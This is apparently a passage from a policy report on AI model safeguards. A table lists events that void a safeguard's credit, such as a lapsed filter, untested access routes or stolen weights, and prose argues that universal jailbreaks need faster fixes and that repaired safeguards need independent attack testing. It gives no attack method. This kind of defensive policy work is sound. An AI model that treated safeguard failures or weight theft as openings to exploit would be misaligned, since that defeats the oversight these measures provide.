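| A safeguard stops running, or the developer drops it | Credit for that safeguard | Recalculate the risk without it |
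| The developer loosens a filter without measuring how many dangerous requests it now misses | Credit for the changed filter | Restore the previous version |
| The developer adds a tool, seller or form of access that nobody has tested | Credit for safeguards on that route | Keep the route closed until testing is complete |
| Someone steals the weights | Credit for filters, bans and monitoring against anyone who may have a copy | Warn governments and reassess the total risk |

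Anthropic's range for quick repairs goes up to ten days. The company's 2025 report allowed 30 days to investigate a serious change and take corrective action. That is too long to leave a universal jailbreak working, and even one day may be too long if the risk is a cyberattack.

When a developer can no longer count on a safeguard, it has to repeat the release decision as if the safeguard did not exist. If the risk is still acceptable, it can keep selling the model. Otherwise, it should restrict the model or take it offline until the safeguard works again. Before the developer counts on the repaired safeguard, testers who did not build the repair should attack the safeguard with at least as much skill, time and access as the testers had before launch.
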